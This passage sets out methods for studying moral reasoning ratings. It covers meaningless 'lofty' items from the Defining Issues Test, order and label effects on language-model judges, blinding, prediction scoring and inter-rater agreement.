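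A few of the considerations are meaningless. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) scattered five such items through *DIT2*, a revision of the test, to catch people who choose statements for their "lofty sound". In a sample story, a father thinks about stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. One consideration is whether stealing would bring about more good for everyone concerned. Another, evidently one of the meaningless ones, is "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?"

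A meaningless item scores 4 points if someone ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. The researchers discard anyone who scores more than 10 across the five stories. Someone who ranked the considerations at random would average

$$5 \times \frac{4+3+2+1}{12} \approx 4.2$$

and, if each story contained one meaningless item, would exceed 10 only about 3% of the time. The cut-off therefore catches people who are drawn to lofty nonsense, not people who answer at random. Rest and colleagues have a separate check for those, which looks for contradictions between ratings and rankings. To set its threshold they made up bad answer sheets, some from a table of random numbers and some with the marks in the shape of a Christmas tree.

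A study of moral answers could use similar items. For the daughter who tells her dying father that his brother has forgiven him, raters might judge how much each of these considerations matters:

| | Plain | Lofty |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Did he ask her for the truth? | Does his dignity as a rational being entitle him to candour? |
| Irrelevant or meaningless | What colour is the hospital? | Is the horizon of forgiveness commensurate with the grammar of farewell? |

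With all four kinds of item, researchers can tell a liking for lofty words apart from a failure to notice that they are empty. A rater who prefers both lofty items to the plain question about the truth is responding to style, while one who prefers only the lofty item about dignity may have a considered view about dignity.

Rest and colleagues discard people who fail the check, but a study of over-attribution should keep them. If evaluators mistake impressive-sounding noise for thought, people who admire lofty nonsense are the most likely to do so, and removing them could hide the effect. Researchers could report the results for everyone and test whether the people who scored highest on the meaningless items also gave the most credit to random reversals.

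Researchers who use model judges only as instruments have no reason to keep a faulty one. GPT-4's high ratings for pseudo-profound sentences suggest that these judges are worth checking. The items should be new, since the published ones may be in a model's training data. For that reason, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) wrote four new dilemmas when they gave the Defining Issues Test to seven models in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*.

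They also presented each dilemma in 48 versions, combining eight orders of the twelve considerations with all six orders of the three possible verdicts. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and GPT-4 scored like a typical graduate student, but on two of the nine dilemmas no model beat chance. Shuffling the order may not be enough, since *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". A careful study would vary both the order and the labels, and drop any judge whose preferences depended on them.

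### A rating protocol

Before collecting any answers, researchers should write down the prompts, the models, the number of runs, the main comparison, whom to exclude, and the rule for choosing which runs raters will see. The rule might be the first four runs of each prompt or four at random, but not the four most interesting. A journal accepted Meincke and colleagues' plan before they ran the main study. A programming error later removed their planned attention checks, and the wording of one question changed. Because the plan was public, readers could see both departures.

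Strict exclusion rules can weaken a study. The old checks on the Defining Issues Test removed 46 of 200 participants, including 58% of the ninth graders, who had the lowest scores. The new, more lenient checks removed only 8 participants and produced slightly stronger results, probably because they kept a wider range of people. Researchers should therefore report how many raters each rule removed and from which groups.

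After reading a model's answer, raters should first predict how often the model will call the daughter's lie permissible if her dying father asks for the truth. If a rater's estimate is $p$ and the actual share over many runs is $q$, her error is

$$(p - q)^2$$

Suppose the model calls the lie permissible in 10% of runs. A rater who estimates 20% has a squared error of 0.01, and one who estimates 50% has a squared error of 0.16.

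A rater might predict the model's verdicts well just by judging the cases herself, so there should be two comparison groups. One would see only the model's original verdict, and the other would see the verdict with reasons taken from a different dilemma. If people who read the real reasons predict no better than these groups, they learned nothing from the reasons about how the model decides. The new cases should include some in which the verdict changes and some in which it stays the same, because a model that calls every action wrong is also easy to predict.

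Raters should score the answer only after that, and they should not learn whether their prediction was right until they have finished scoring. Separate scales worked better than a single judgment for RANDOM-PARRY. Suitable scales here would cover whether the reasons fit the case, whether they support the verdict, how the answer treats the opposing view, how well it reads and how far the rater would trust it. Separate scales help only if raters judge each one independently. Ratings on the ten scales in the modified Moral Turing Test agreed well enough for Aharoni and colleagues to average them, but some of that agreement may have come from raters liking a passage in general and scoring it higher on every scale.

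At the end, raters should say who or what they think wrote the answers and what they think the study was about. If most of them guess correctly, the blinding failed. Asking earlier would make them look for clues.

Finally, the researchers should report how far raters agreed beyond chance. A common measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater calls 70% of answers deep, they will agree on 58% by chance alone. Actual agreement on 80% then gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.52. When Aharoni and colleagues had two people sort participants' comments into themes, only the theme of reason against emotion reached moderate agreement, at 0.65, so they analysed no others. Raters may reasonably disagree about whether an argument is convincing, but if they can't agree on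 whether it mentions the father's request, something is wrong with the instructions.

### What blinding leaves in place

Raters who don't know the source of an answer may still agree closely because they share a taste for fluent prose. Maier, who has studied biases in models' moral advice, warned in an interview with PsyPost that answers that seem compelling are not necessarily sound. The Defining Issues Test limits the influence of fluency by reducing each line of thought to a short fragment. Researchers could do the same with a model's answer, showing raters only "he has days to live" and "he asked for the truth". But fragments leave out how the answer weighs one reason against another, which is part of its depth.

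Style can also reveal the source. Garcia and colleagues had one model shorten another model's answers and add typos. Participants then found it harder to identify the source, but they still did better than chance, partly because human writers used the first person more often. The rewriting also removed the models' advantage on the most personal dilemmas. Participants may have preferred the original style, or the shorter versions may have lost some of the reasons.

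Matching steady and varying sets of answers in style cannot hide the variation itself. A rater who sees two verdicts of "permissible" and two of "wrong" knows that the verdict changed. Researchers can still keep her from knowing that the study is about such changes, most easily by showing her only one kind of set.
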